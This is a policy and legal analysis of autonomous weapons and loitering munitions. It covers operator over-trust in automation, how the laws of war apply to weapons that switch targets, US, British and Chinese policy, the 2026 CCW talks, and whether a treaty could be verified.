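Research on automation supports this worry. Operators tend to monitor a system less closely the more reliable they believe it is, especially if they have other tasks or several systems to watch. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries were involved in two friendly-fire incidents that the study attributes to operators who could not regain a grasp of the situation in time. A Patriot commander described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The study finds a similar problem in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, when the autopilot suddenly returned control to the pilots.

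Operators can also trust a machine too little. Boulanin and colleagues say they may then ignore correct information from it, and give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

None of this evidence comes from loitering munitions, whose operators work under different conditions. A Patriot crew watches symbols on a radar display and may have seconds to stop a missile aimed at its own side. The operator of a loitering munition often has a video picture and can usually let a doubtful target go without anyone on their own side dying. That should make over-trust less dangerous. But a tired soldier watching ten small video feeds near the front might do no better than the Patriot crews. No public experiment seems to measure how often operators of these munitions accept a wrong suggestion.

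Better software could even fail to reduce false attacks. Suppose 10 of every 100 targets it suggests are wrong and an alert operator catches nine, so one false attack gets through. An improved version suggests only two wrong targets in 100, but the operator has come to trust it and catches 40% of them. On average, 1.2 false attacks now get through. (These numbers are invented, and the operator might of course stay alert.)

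Training helps, particularly if operators learn where the software fails and keep practising. Giving them an active task also helps. Boulanin and colleagues report that people are more mentally engaged when they search for a target than when they monitor a machine doing the search. An interface can also show how uncertain an identification is. All of these measures get harder to sustain as one operator handles more weapons.

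### The case for more autonomy

Autonomy can weaken human control, but it can also prevent attacks that nobody wanted. A missile that flies to coordinates hits whatever is there. If a bus has parked where the launcher stood, a weapon with good onboard recognition could abort the attack, much as the Harpy breaks off when a radar shuts down. According to Watts, the United States has argued at the UN that autonomy could reduce the risk to civilians and help carry out commanders' intentions.

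Defenders of these weapons can also point to human error. People chose the school in Minab and the gas station in Zaporizhzhia. A drone can also fall into a street when jamming cuts its link to the pilot, so a target lock that carries it on to a tank in a field may protect bystanders.

Loitering munitions also give operators more time to decide. If a family walks into the street, the munition can circle until they have gone, whereas a mortar crew can't call back a shell. IAI says that a Harop operator can abort an attack and try again with the same munition. Dan Gettinger and Arthur Holland Michel, whom Bode and Watts cite, argue that this ability to wait may help users tell fighters from civilians better than they could with mortars, rockets or small missiles.

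The argument about refusal is sound, but it only supports using recognition as an extra check on a target that a person has chosen. Suppose operators pick the wrong object in 5 of 100 attacks and the software refuses 60% of those. Only two false attacks remain, provided the operators don't become careless because they know the software will check. If the same software may search for a replacement whenever it refuses a target, it can add false attacks of its own, so a maker who demonstrates the refusal hasn't shown that the search is safe. In the earlier example with 200 civilian vehicles, the software would wrongly accept two of them over a full search.

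Loitering helps only while someone can use the extra time. With a data link, ten more minutes over a village let the operator notice a child or ask a colleague for a second opinion. The village can also change in that time, and without a link nobody can update the munition's orders. Even with a link, an operator whose munition can't land may feel pressure to find something to hit before the battery runs out.

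### Evidence that would decide between the views

The best test of supervision would show trained operators realistic video, with some wrong suggestions planted among the right ones, and vary the number of munitions, the delay and the stress. If operators with ten munitions rejected nearly all the planted errors, Bode and Watts's worry would be much less convincing. If they approved most of them, an approval button would be poor evidence of human control.

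Armies could also use combat records to show how often operators called off attacks and why, how long before impact the link failed, and what the weapon then hit. To assess recognition software, they would need to compare the wrong targets it rejected with those it selected. Publishing such figures needn't reveal a weapon's design. Watts notes that the United States has already described to a UN meeting how people and automation share the work in one of its air-defence systems.

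A new munition also has to be compared with whatever the army would otherwise have used, which might be a mortar, an older missile or nothing at all. If the new munition is half as likely to hit the wrong thing per attack, but is so cheap that the army makes four times as many attacks, the total number of mistaken hits doubles.

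## What do the laws of war require of a weapon that can change its target?

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 contains an early treaty rule for weapons that have lost their target. It deals mainly with sea mines, but it also forbids navies to use torpedoes "which do not become harmless when they have missed their mark". A live torpedo that missed a warship could sink a fishing boat hours later. Similarly, an anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a drifting mine must do so within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. (The U.S. State Department publishes the full text.)

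If the torpedo rule covered missiles, a missile that flies to a safe crash point when it can't find its target would meet it. The Exocet that seems to have flown through a decoy cloud and hit the *Atlantic Conveyor* would not. A missile that moves on to the second target on its list is a harder case, because it has missed its first mark but a person also chose the second. That human choice is a much weaker defence if the second entry is only a type of vehicle somewhere within a set area.

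The one-hour limit would be a poor model for aircraft, because a mine drifting at two kilometres an hour can threaten ships two kilometres away before it must become harmless, while a munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour could travel 100 kilometres.

The convention also has little legal force. It applies only if every state fighting in the war is a party, and *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a US Naval War College study, concludes that it has never strictly applied in any war since. The study does find that the convention influenced customary law on sea mines, the rules that bind states because they follow them in practice and accept them as law. For missiles and loitering munitions, lawyers have to work mostly from the general rules on attacks.

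### Three duties

Those rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty whose official text is in the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Three of them matter most here:

- Distinction: attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: don't launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
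- Precautions: do everything feasible to verify the target, limit civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

*Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, an encyclopedia article, lists 175 parties as of June 2025. The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey haven't signed it. The Tomahawk, the Harpy and the Kargu-2 are therefore all made in countries outside the treaty. Those countries' armed forces must still follow the three duties because they are also customary law, although states disagree about some details.

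To apply the duties to a target list, a lawyer has to decide when the attack begins. The ICRC argues that it begins when a person activates the weapon, because that may be the last chance anyone has to judge the attack. Planners would then have to be satisfied before launch that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time in its flight, would be lawful, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC acknowledges that others define an attack differently.

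### Can a type of target be lawful in advance?

An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

A rocket launcher passes the first test by its nature, almost wherever it is. A hotel passes only while troops use it, and a hill only while its position matters. The ICRC therefore thinks autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships. In its counterexample, a weapon that targets utility trucks because enemy soldiers have been driving them might strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

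Even a launcher can fail the second test if it is burnt out. Destroying it usually gains nothing, so it is probably no longer a military objective, although its shape still matches the profile. In the river-crossing example, planners who knew that aircraft had bombed the box the day before should have expected wrecks there. Planners can therefore judge a target type in advance only for a particular area and a short time.

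Recognition errors also matter legally. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack, and therefore unlawful, to activate a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes. A commander who knew that the munition in the earlier example would mistake about two civilian vehicles for targets in a full search could hardly claim that a strike on a bus was unexpected. But the law sets no maximum error rate, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it is lawful to use a munition with a 2% chance of a false attack.

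People are even harder to judge in advance. The law protects a soldier who surrenders, but states disagree on what a white flag means, and no target profile could settle that disagreement. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium are among those that treat the flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate.

### Weighing harm at an unknown place and time

Proportionality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect before the attack, not on how many people died. If the target is any launcher within a search area, both the military gain and the civilian harm depend on where the weapon finds one.

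Suppose a launcher is equally likely to be in any of ten places. Nine are empty fields, and the tenth is beside a clinic, where a strike would probably kill 40 people. A commander might accept the average of four expected deaths to destroy a launcher, but the average hides the possible strike beside the clinic, which the same commander would probably reject if it were considered by itself.

The ICRC's requirement that every possible strike be lawful rules out this kind of averaging. Planners would have to exclude the clinic from the search area or not launch. A defender of averaging could reply that the rule concerns "expected" harm, and that armies have always had to accept some chance that a shell will go astray. That reply is fair for malfunctions but much less convincing for the strike beside the clinic, which would happen with the weapon working as planned.

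Military advantage can also be hard to define. Britain, France, Germany and several other states measure it over an attack as a whole, not strike by strike. The ICRC accepts this for several munitions sent against radars in one operation to break an air-defence system, since destroying each radar is worth more as part of that plan. But it insists that the attack be a finite event. Otherwise, a planner could justify almost any entry on a long list by citing the value of the whole list.

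### Calling off an attack when nobody is watching

Article 57 of the protocol requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The article doesn't specify who must notice. If a missile has no data link, people might not find out about either problem until the strike is over.

In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), the American law professor Eric Jensen points out that this problem is old. Nobody could recall a stone from a catapult, and armies lawfully fire shells and missiles they can't recall. Jensen thinks the duty to cancel an attack with these weapons ends at launch, but also writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using either outside information or their own. If so, a weapon that chooses its target in flight has to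 meet a higher standard than a shell.

The ICRC argues that users should be able to monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time, or else it should have a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism. It also argues that a commander may be legally required to use a weapon that people can call off when doing so is feasible. "Feasible" means practically possible given all the circumstances, including military ones, so an army that has run out of missiles with data links isn't necessarily breaking the law by firing one without a data link.

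### The ferry

A hypothetical case shows how these duties fit together. A navy wants to sink an enemy patrol boat. The planner loads the boat's berth as the first target and, as the second, a naval fuel barge at a quay 40 kilometres along the coast. A satellite image from 05:00 shows no other vessel at the quay. The missile, which has no data link, launches at 06:20. At 07:00 a ferry with 120 people aboard docks beside the barge. The missile reaches the berth at 07:05, but the boat has sailed, so the missile turns to the barge and hits it at 07:08.

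| | Information available | Information missing |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The quay was empty at 05:00, and the missile could reach it at about 07:08 | The ferry's arrival, unless the planner had looked up the timetable |
| Commander | Both targets were military, and the planner expected no civilians near either | The age of the image, and whether anyone had checked the quay for 07:08 |
| Missile | Sensor data showing an empty berth and then an object that matched the barge | Any data on the ferry or its passengers |

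The barge was a valid target and the missile recognised it correctly, so this isn't a false attack. The navy probably complied with the duty of distinction. Whether it complied with the other two duties depends largely on the timetable.

If the ferry docks at 07:00 every morning, the planner could have found that out in a few minutes, so its presence was reasonably foreseeable. In that case, the navy launched an attack that could kill dozens of people to destroy a fuel barge. The value of the patrol boat doesn't justify those deaths, since the missile goes to the barge only when the boat isn't there. But if the ferry had broken down at sea and put in at the quay unannounced, the same deaths might well have been lawful. They would still be a reason to doubt whether anyone should use a busy quay as a second target.

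Several precautions were feasible. The simplest was to permit the switch only when the ferry was not in port. The planner could also have chosen a crash point at sea or asked for a missile with a data link. With a link, an operator who saw the ferry would have been required to call off the attack, and would have had about three minutes to do so after the missile turned away from the berth.

A missile aimed only at the barge could have killed the same people, but its planner would have had only one place and one arrival time to check, and would probably have thought about the ferry. A second target needs the same check for a different arrival time, and the planner can easily skip it because they hope the missile will never go there.

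Ordering the list can also be a legal decision. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57 requires the attacker to choose the one where an attack is likely to endanger civilians least. If another fuel barge of equal value had been anchored offshore, the planner should have ranked it above the one at the quay. A weapon that ranks objects by priority and confidence alone can't make that choice, because neither number reflects whether civilians are nearby. Jensen accepts that an autonomous weapon would have to make such choices correctly, and suggests testing this in its weapon review.

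### Weapon reviews

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This review happens before anyone loads a target. A thorough review can also set conditions on a weapon's use. For the river-crossing munition, it might permit attacks on listed places anywhere but allow searches by target type only where there are no civilian vehicles.

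Many states seem to ignore the obligation. Fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, according to a 2019 count given in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026), though the true number could be higher because states usually keep reviews secret. The United States and Israel conduct reviews even though they aren't parties to Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains Article 36. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 is customary law.

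Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "respect and to ensure respect" for the laws of war, may be another legal basis for reviews. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja argue that a state which fields military AI without checking whether anyone can use it lawfully has failed to take a reasonable step towards meeting this duty. Their *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) notes that the duty doesn't end when a weapon enters service, which makes it a better fit for software that keeps changing. Buchan agrees that Common Article 1 requires a review, but a narrower one. It would come just before fielding and cover only the laws of war, while an Article 36 review starts earlier and covers all the international law that binds the state.

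The Netherlands and Switzerland say that a missile's legal review must consider its targeting sensor. The review should also consider the target library and the rules for switching targets, since they determine what the missile attacks. Software that helps people write the target list is less certain to be reviewed. Buchan considers software that identifies targets a "means of warfare", which Article 36 covers, but notes that the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

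Reviewers assess whether a missile can be used lawfully. They don't check each day's target coordinates, so even a perfect review of the Tomahawk would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab.

#### Does an update need a new review?

Under US Army rules, a change that soldiers make to a weapon in the field invalidates the original legal opinion if it substantially alters the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, discuss a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the recognition software stops detecting the tanks. Engineers could retrain the software within hours. The lawyers don't say whether that update would invalidate the opinion, and they want the Army to define more clearly which changes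 do.

Other tests are stricter or looser:

- The ICRC wants a new review whenever a change in functioning affects how the weapon selects or engages targets, which would cover most retraining.
- Buchan looks for a "material change". Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel wouldn't be one.
- Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, so less depends on any single update.

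Loading new coordinates doesn't make a new weapon, and the ordinary duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions cover that change. Adding supply trucks to the target list of a munition approved for launchers should require a new review under any of these tests, because it changes what the munition may attack. The tyre update falls between these two cases. It is meant to find the same tanks as before, but software trained to accept tanks covered in tyres might also accept a lorry carrying scrap tyres. Only a retest on the old look-alikes would show whether the anticipated effects have changed.

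A central office in Washington can't easily review updates that arrive every few days. McKee and Colclough suggest letting unit lawyers do the first review, or approving a base system once and leaving its modifications to commands in the theatre. This would be faster, but a lawyer near the front may not have the test data or anyone who can explain it. Goussac and Liivoja note that the makers hold much of the necessary information and may not want to share it because of trade secrets or potential liability. As a workable compromise, the original review could define which updates are acceptable, such as those that add no target types and cause no new errors on a fixed set of civilian vehicles. Any other update would go back to the reviewers.

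### Who is responsible?

Several people usually share responsibility for a strike, and the law doesn't treat them all alike.

| | Main duty | In the ferry case |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Take feasible precautions for every entry | Probably at fault if the timetable was easy to find |
| Commander | Decide whether to attack, and prevent violations by subordinates | At fault if the briefing left obvious gaps that nobody asked about |
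| Operator | Call off an attack that is clearly unlawful, where possible | No role after launch without a link |
| Maker | Mainly duties under national law and contracts | Probably none, if the missile worked as described |
| State | Answer for its armed forces and pay compensation where due | Responsible if the attack was unlawful, whoever made the mistake |

The precautions in Article 57 bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack". During the negotiations, Switzerland complained that this wording might burden junior officers with responsibility that belonged to their superiors. Jensen reads the phrase as covering commanders at every level and the people who develop and approve a weapon, and concludes that autonomous weapons leave no accountability gap. Responsibility was already spread across many people before weapons could choose targets. In an example Jensen borrows from the legal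 scholar Merel Ekelhof, a fighter pilot in bad weather bombs a target that other people chose and checked. The pilot never sees the target and has to trust the briefing and the aircraft's computer.

That is a good answer to the claim that nobody would be responsible, but it doesn't mean anyone would be punished. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and forgetting to check a ferry timetable is more likely to be carelessness. If five people each made a small mistake, a prosecutor might be unable to convict any of them. The law professor Laura Dickinson, whom Jensen cites, therefore recommends administrative inquiries, which can discipline individuals and change procedures without proving a crime. An inquiry into the ferry strike could require a time check on every secondary target, which would probably save more lives than a trial.

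A manufacturer bears more responsibility if it knew its software confused ferries with warships and didn't tell the buyer. Its liability would depend mostly on national law. The state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the company, because the state had a duty to review the weapon and chose to use it.

### Is the existing law enough?

Jensen argues that the existing rules require an analysis but do not require a human to perform it. If a machine could someday distinguish targets and weigh civilian harm better than people do, insisting on human judgement would lead to avoidable deaths. The US Defense Department's general counsel, Paul Ney, similarly said in 2019 that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". Britain has argued that nobody has produced clear evidence that existing law is inadequate.

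The ICRC replies that the rules already require people to make these judgements about particular circumstances. It also says that states disagree about which limits follow from the rules, and it wants a treaty to settle those limits. Bode and Watts add that practice is changing faster than the law. Armies are fielding munitions that cover wide areas and can attack objects that aren't always military, and each new use makes the next one seem more normal.

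The two sides are closer on current weapons than this suggests. Jensen says states may not develop or use an autonomous weapon that can't apply precautions. A missile that simply moves to the next target on its list does no weighing, so its lawfulness depends on what people worked out before launch, much as the ICRC says. The two sides disagree more about future machines that might do the weighing themselves.

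Existing law already prohibits many bad attacks. For example, it forbids attacking a gas station that is serving only civilians, as the one hit in Zaporizhzhia appears to have been, whether a person or software steers the drone. It is much less useful to an engineer who needs to know how large a search box may be, or how long a munition may search for targets after its link fails. Goussac and Liivoja similarly argue that reviews apply existing standards but can't create new ones that states share.

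States have written numerical limits on weapons into treaties before. The 1907 Hague convention on naval mines required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions from its ban if, among other conditions, each submunition is designed to engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself. A court could not have derived the number ten from the principle of distinction. If states want a maximum search time or area for munitions that search for a type of target, they will have to negotiate one.

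## What do governments require, and could a treaty be checked?

No treaty yet limits how long or how widely a munition may search for a type of target, so the detailed rules are national. The United States has probably published the most detailed set. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior approval for most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

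### Six approvals

Three officials must agree at each review. Two of them take part in both reviews: the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second most senior American military officer. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

Before development, reviewers must verify from the design and plans that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the way the weapon selects targets accounts for risks to non-targets. The weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its users intend. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review, and the developers need a plan for testing.

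Before the weapon is fielded, the officials check that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and that crews have training and controls they can understand. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the surroundings or the data that could cause failures. The developers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unwanted behaviour.

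The directive sets no maximum false-attack rate, search area or flight time. Its glossary refers to reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", and makes clear that this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking anything. In principle, three officials could approve a munition like the one in the example with two launchers and 200 trucks, which makes a false attack in half its searches, although the lawyers would probably object before they did.

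A modified weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. Adding a target type would very likely count as a substantial difference. Whether retraining for new camouflage would count is as unclear here as it is for legal reviews, though the directive requires testing after any change.

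The review process has two gaps. Formal development begins only after a good deal of design work, so a laboratory can build and fly an experimental weapon without senior approval. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require anyone to announce it.

### Why the semi-autonomous label matters

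Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises and the targets are equipment;
- autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, on the same two conditions;
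- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming.

Only the semi-autonomous exemption is much use to the maker of a cruise missile or loitering munition that carries a warhead into enemy territory.

The river-crossing munition needs no senior review if its users intend to load only the ammunition store and the truck that the drone filmed, and have procedures to keep other launchers out of the seeker's view. If they also intend to load "any launcher in the box", it needs six approvals from four officials. A programme manager who wants to avoid delay therefore has a reason to say that nobody intends to load such an entry, even if the software could handle it. Just Security notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and are semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy.

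An exempt weapon still has to pass testing and a legal review, and its sponsors are supposed to document the reason for the exemption before development and again before fielding. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. An officer who loaded the launcher box into a semi-autonomous munition without that approval would be breaking the rules, but nobody outside the department sees the paperwork or the mission file.

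Outsiders also don't know how often the reviews happen. According to Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through senior review by 2019, and a defence official declined to discuss individual systems when the group asked in January 2023. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as still largely unwilling to share information in 2026. The directive allows an offensive fully autonomous weapon after review or under a waiver, and officials haven't said whether they have approved one. Just Security therefore reads too much into the directive when it concludes that the United States doesn't currently authorise any such weapon.

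Officials have also described the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official cites the directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The phrase doesn't appear in the 2023 text. It wasn't in the 2012 version either, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out while the department was preparing the 2023 update. The official may be right about what American forces do in practice, but they could stop keeping a human in the loop without any change to the directive.

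### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered the update in June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It was due by 3 September and must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy on military AI.

That policy could support quite different directives. One part calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which an official could read as permission to shorten the senior reviews. Another requires AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with rigorous testing. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. If the update applied that definition to each munition in flight, it would rule out one that searches for targets without a data link. The definition could also mean only that engineers can correct the software before the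 next launch.

Three months after the deadline, no updated directive appears to be public. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the update without publishing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same deadline, so some of the new rules could be secret. Until a replacement is published, outsiders can hold the department only to the 2023 text.

In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego objected mainly to haste. He also raised the dangers of friendly fire and lost bases. He asked whether allies know when autonomous weapons are in or crossing their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for such weapons, has any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He requested answers by 26 June but had heard nothing when NOTUS spoke to him the following week, and no reply seems to be public. He also told NOTUS that taking people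 out of the decision to kill would make it easier to go to war.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, is less worried about the update because the armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable weapons. That argument is reasonable for engines and fuzes but weaker for false attacks, which units may never hear about. Horowitz still thinks Congress should require human judgement by law.

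*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee that would turn the existing review process into law. Autonomous weapons would need a way for operators to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. A central repository would collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), whose budget the Pentagon had asked to cut by two-thirds.

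The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Negotiators were still working on a final bill in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*, so none of these requirements was law yet. The GAO's October survey of Pentagon AI projects suggests that voluntary guidance is a poor substitute for legal requirements.

### A doctrine in which the software starts

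According to The Straits Times, the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 has a chapter on the future that predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that fast wars and adversaries' progress may require fully autonomous systems.

For a munition with a target list, the size of this change depends on what "human monitoring" means. It could mean that an operator must approve each switch of target the software proposes, or only that an operator may object before the munition attacks.

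The same document warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for the effects of a strike and for obeying the law. It says AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that need clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. Doctrine doesn't approve weapons, so a munition that attacks types of target would still have to go through the directive's reviews. But doctrine affects what officers train for and what the services ask industry to build, and a review panel may find it harder to refuse a weapon that the department's own doctrine calls for.

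### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous and robotic systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the timetable. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and bring the command to initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Project Agincourt is directing the work.

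The command doesn't exist yet. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it under existing law, but the Senate has to confirm its commander, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the command in the defence bill as shaky.

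The memo tells the command to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in quantity, and to "win the cost exchange", meaning that the fighting should cost the enemy more. The published mission statement does not mention avoiding wrong attacks. That may not matter, since the directive applies to the whole department, including any new command. The Senate's rival plan raises a more specific worry because it would give a similar command authority over operational testing. A headquarters that leaders judge by how many munitions it fields would also help decide whether those munitions had passed.

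### Britain and China

British policy is worded more loosely. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its 2022 policy on military AI, the Ministry of Defence rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". This can mean real-time supervision or operating limits that people set beforehand. A British munition could therefore search a small area for launchers without a data link, if its users had set the area and time limit carefully enough. The policy doesn't depend on the American distinction between a particular truck and a model of truck. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, made named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the ministry.

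China's 2022 working paper for the CCW talks described an unacceptable autonomous weapon by five features: it is lethal, no human controls it at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills regardless of conditions or targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, hardly any would qualify. A self-destruct timer or a fixed search box would be enough to exclude a munition.

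The Chinese paper also describes acceptable weapons, which people control throughout and can halt at any time. The original Harpy, which China bought, doesn't seem to meet that standard, because its crew can't call it back. But it doesn't count as unacceptable under the five features either, since it attacks only radars on frequencies loaded into it. Weapons that hunt for a type of target inside set limits are the kind most in dispute, and they seem to fit neither description. The paper is a negotiating position, not an order to Chinese forces, and China doesn't appear to have published a domestic approval procedure comparable to the American one.

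| State | Published standard | A munition searching a box for launchers, with no link |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate" human judgement, with two senior reviews | Possible after review or a waiver |
| Britain | Human involvement suited to the context, which may come before launch | Probably possible if the limits are tight |
| China | Opposes weapons with five extreme features; acceptable ones can be halted at any time | Unclear |

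### The text of September 2026

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. For its last three years, under the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, its task was to agree "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. It adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as United Nations (2026) transcripts record. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement by 128 countries the next day, before the text was public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

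The wording that matters most for target lists is in an earlier draft, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025). States should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", partly by making sure that those responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects. They are to do so by restricting the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" that it can undertake by itself. (The group kept revising the draft after December 2025, so the adopted wording may differ.)

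Planners can load all four of those limits before launch, but the draft gives no numbers for them. A state could let a weapon search 7,000 square kilometres for six hours and still say that it had restricted duration and area. The requirement that people be able to anticipate the effects is stricter, since nobody can anticipate much about a search that large in a populated region. However, each state would judge whether its own weapons meet it.

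Delegates disagreed most over the word "control". WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks, reports that at the March session the United States refused to accept "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Many delegations thought that too weak. An operator who launched a munition in good faith at a badly chosen area might satisfy the American wording, even if nobody could intervene after launch.

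The word "control" seems to have stayed in the final text, judging by a closing statement from Turkey that the United Nations recorded. Although states reached consensus on the text, the Turkish delegation said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and don't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

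### Two more years

The next decision was up to the CCW's review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN General Assembly committee resolution on autonomous weapons that called for negotiating an instrument.

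Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, instead suggested 15 days in each of two years, with a draft by 2028.

UN talks on autonomous weapons ran past four in the morning on Saturday, 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. The agreement gives experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "negotiate", so participants settled on "develop"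 (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. Both are right. The CCW had only discussed these weapons for more than ten years, and it now has a mandate to draft a text. But the UN secretary-general had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, and any state that dislikes the result in 2028 can still block it.

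The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. In a paper for the September session, it argued for keeping the existing elements and adding its rule about objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). Russia and Israel have argued for years that the existing laws of war are enough, and the United States has said much the same.

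States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get stricter rules, and sooner. But the United States, Russia, China and Israel never joined either of those treaties, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the mine ban because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main makers would bind mostly states that don't build them, though it might still make buyers more cautious.

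### What an inspector could see

Suppose states agreed that no munition may search for a type of target for more than 30 minutes or over more than ten square kilometres unless an operator approves each attack. An inspector could examine a munition's wings, warhead, seeker and computer and still not know whether the next crew would load one set of coordinates or a search area full of villages.

Inspectors could find a violation by checking a fairly small sample. If 5% of a large stockpile carried forbidden software, checking 59 munitions at random would turn up at least one violation with 95% probability, by the same arithmetic as for test flights. But the result would hold only for the day of the visit, because the state could load different software that night. New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Such infrequent inspections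 could work because missiles and submarines take years to build and are hard to hide, whereas engineers can copy a program onto a thousand munitions in hours.

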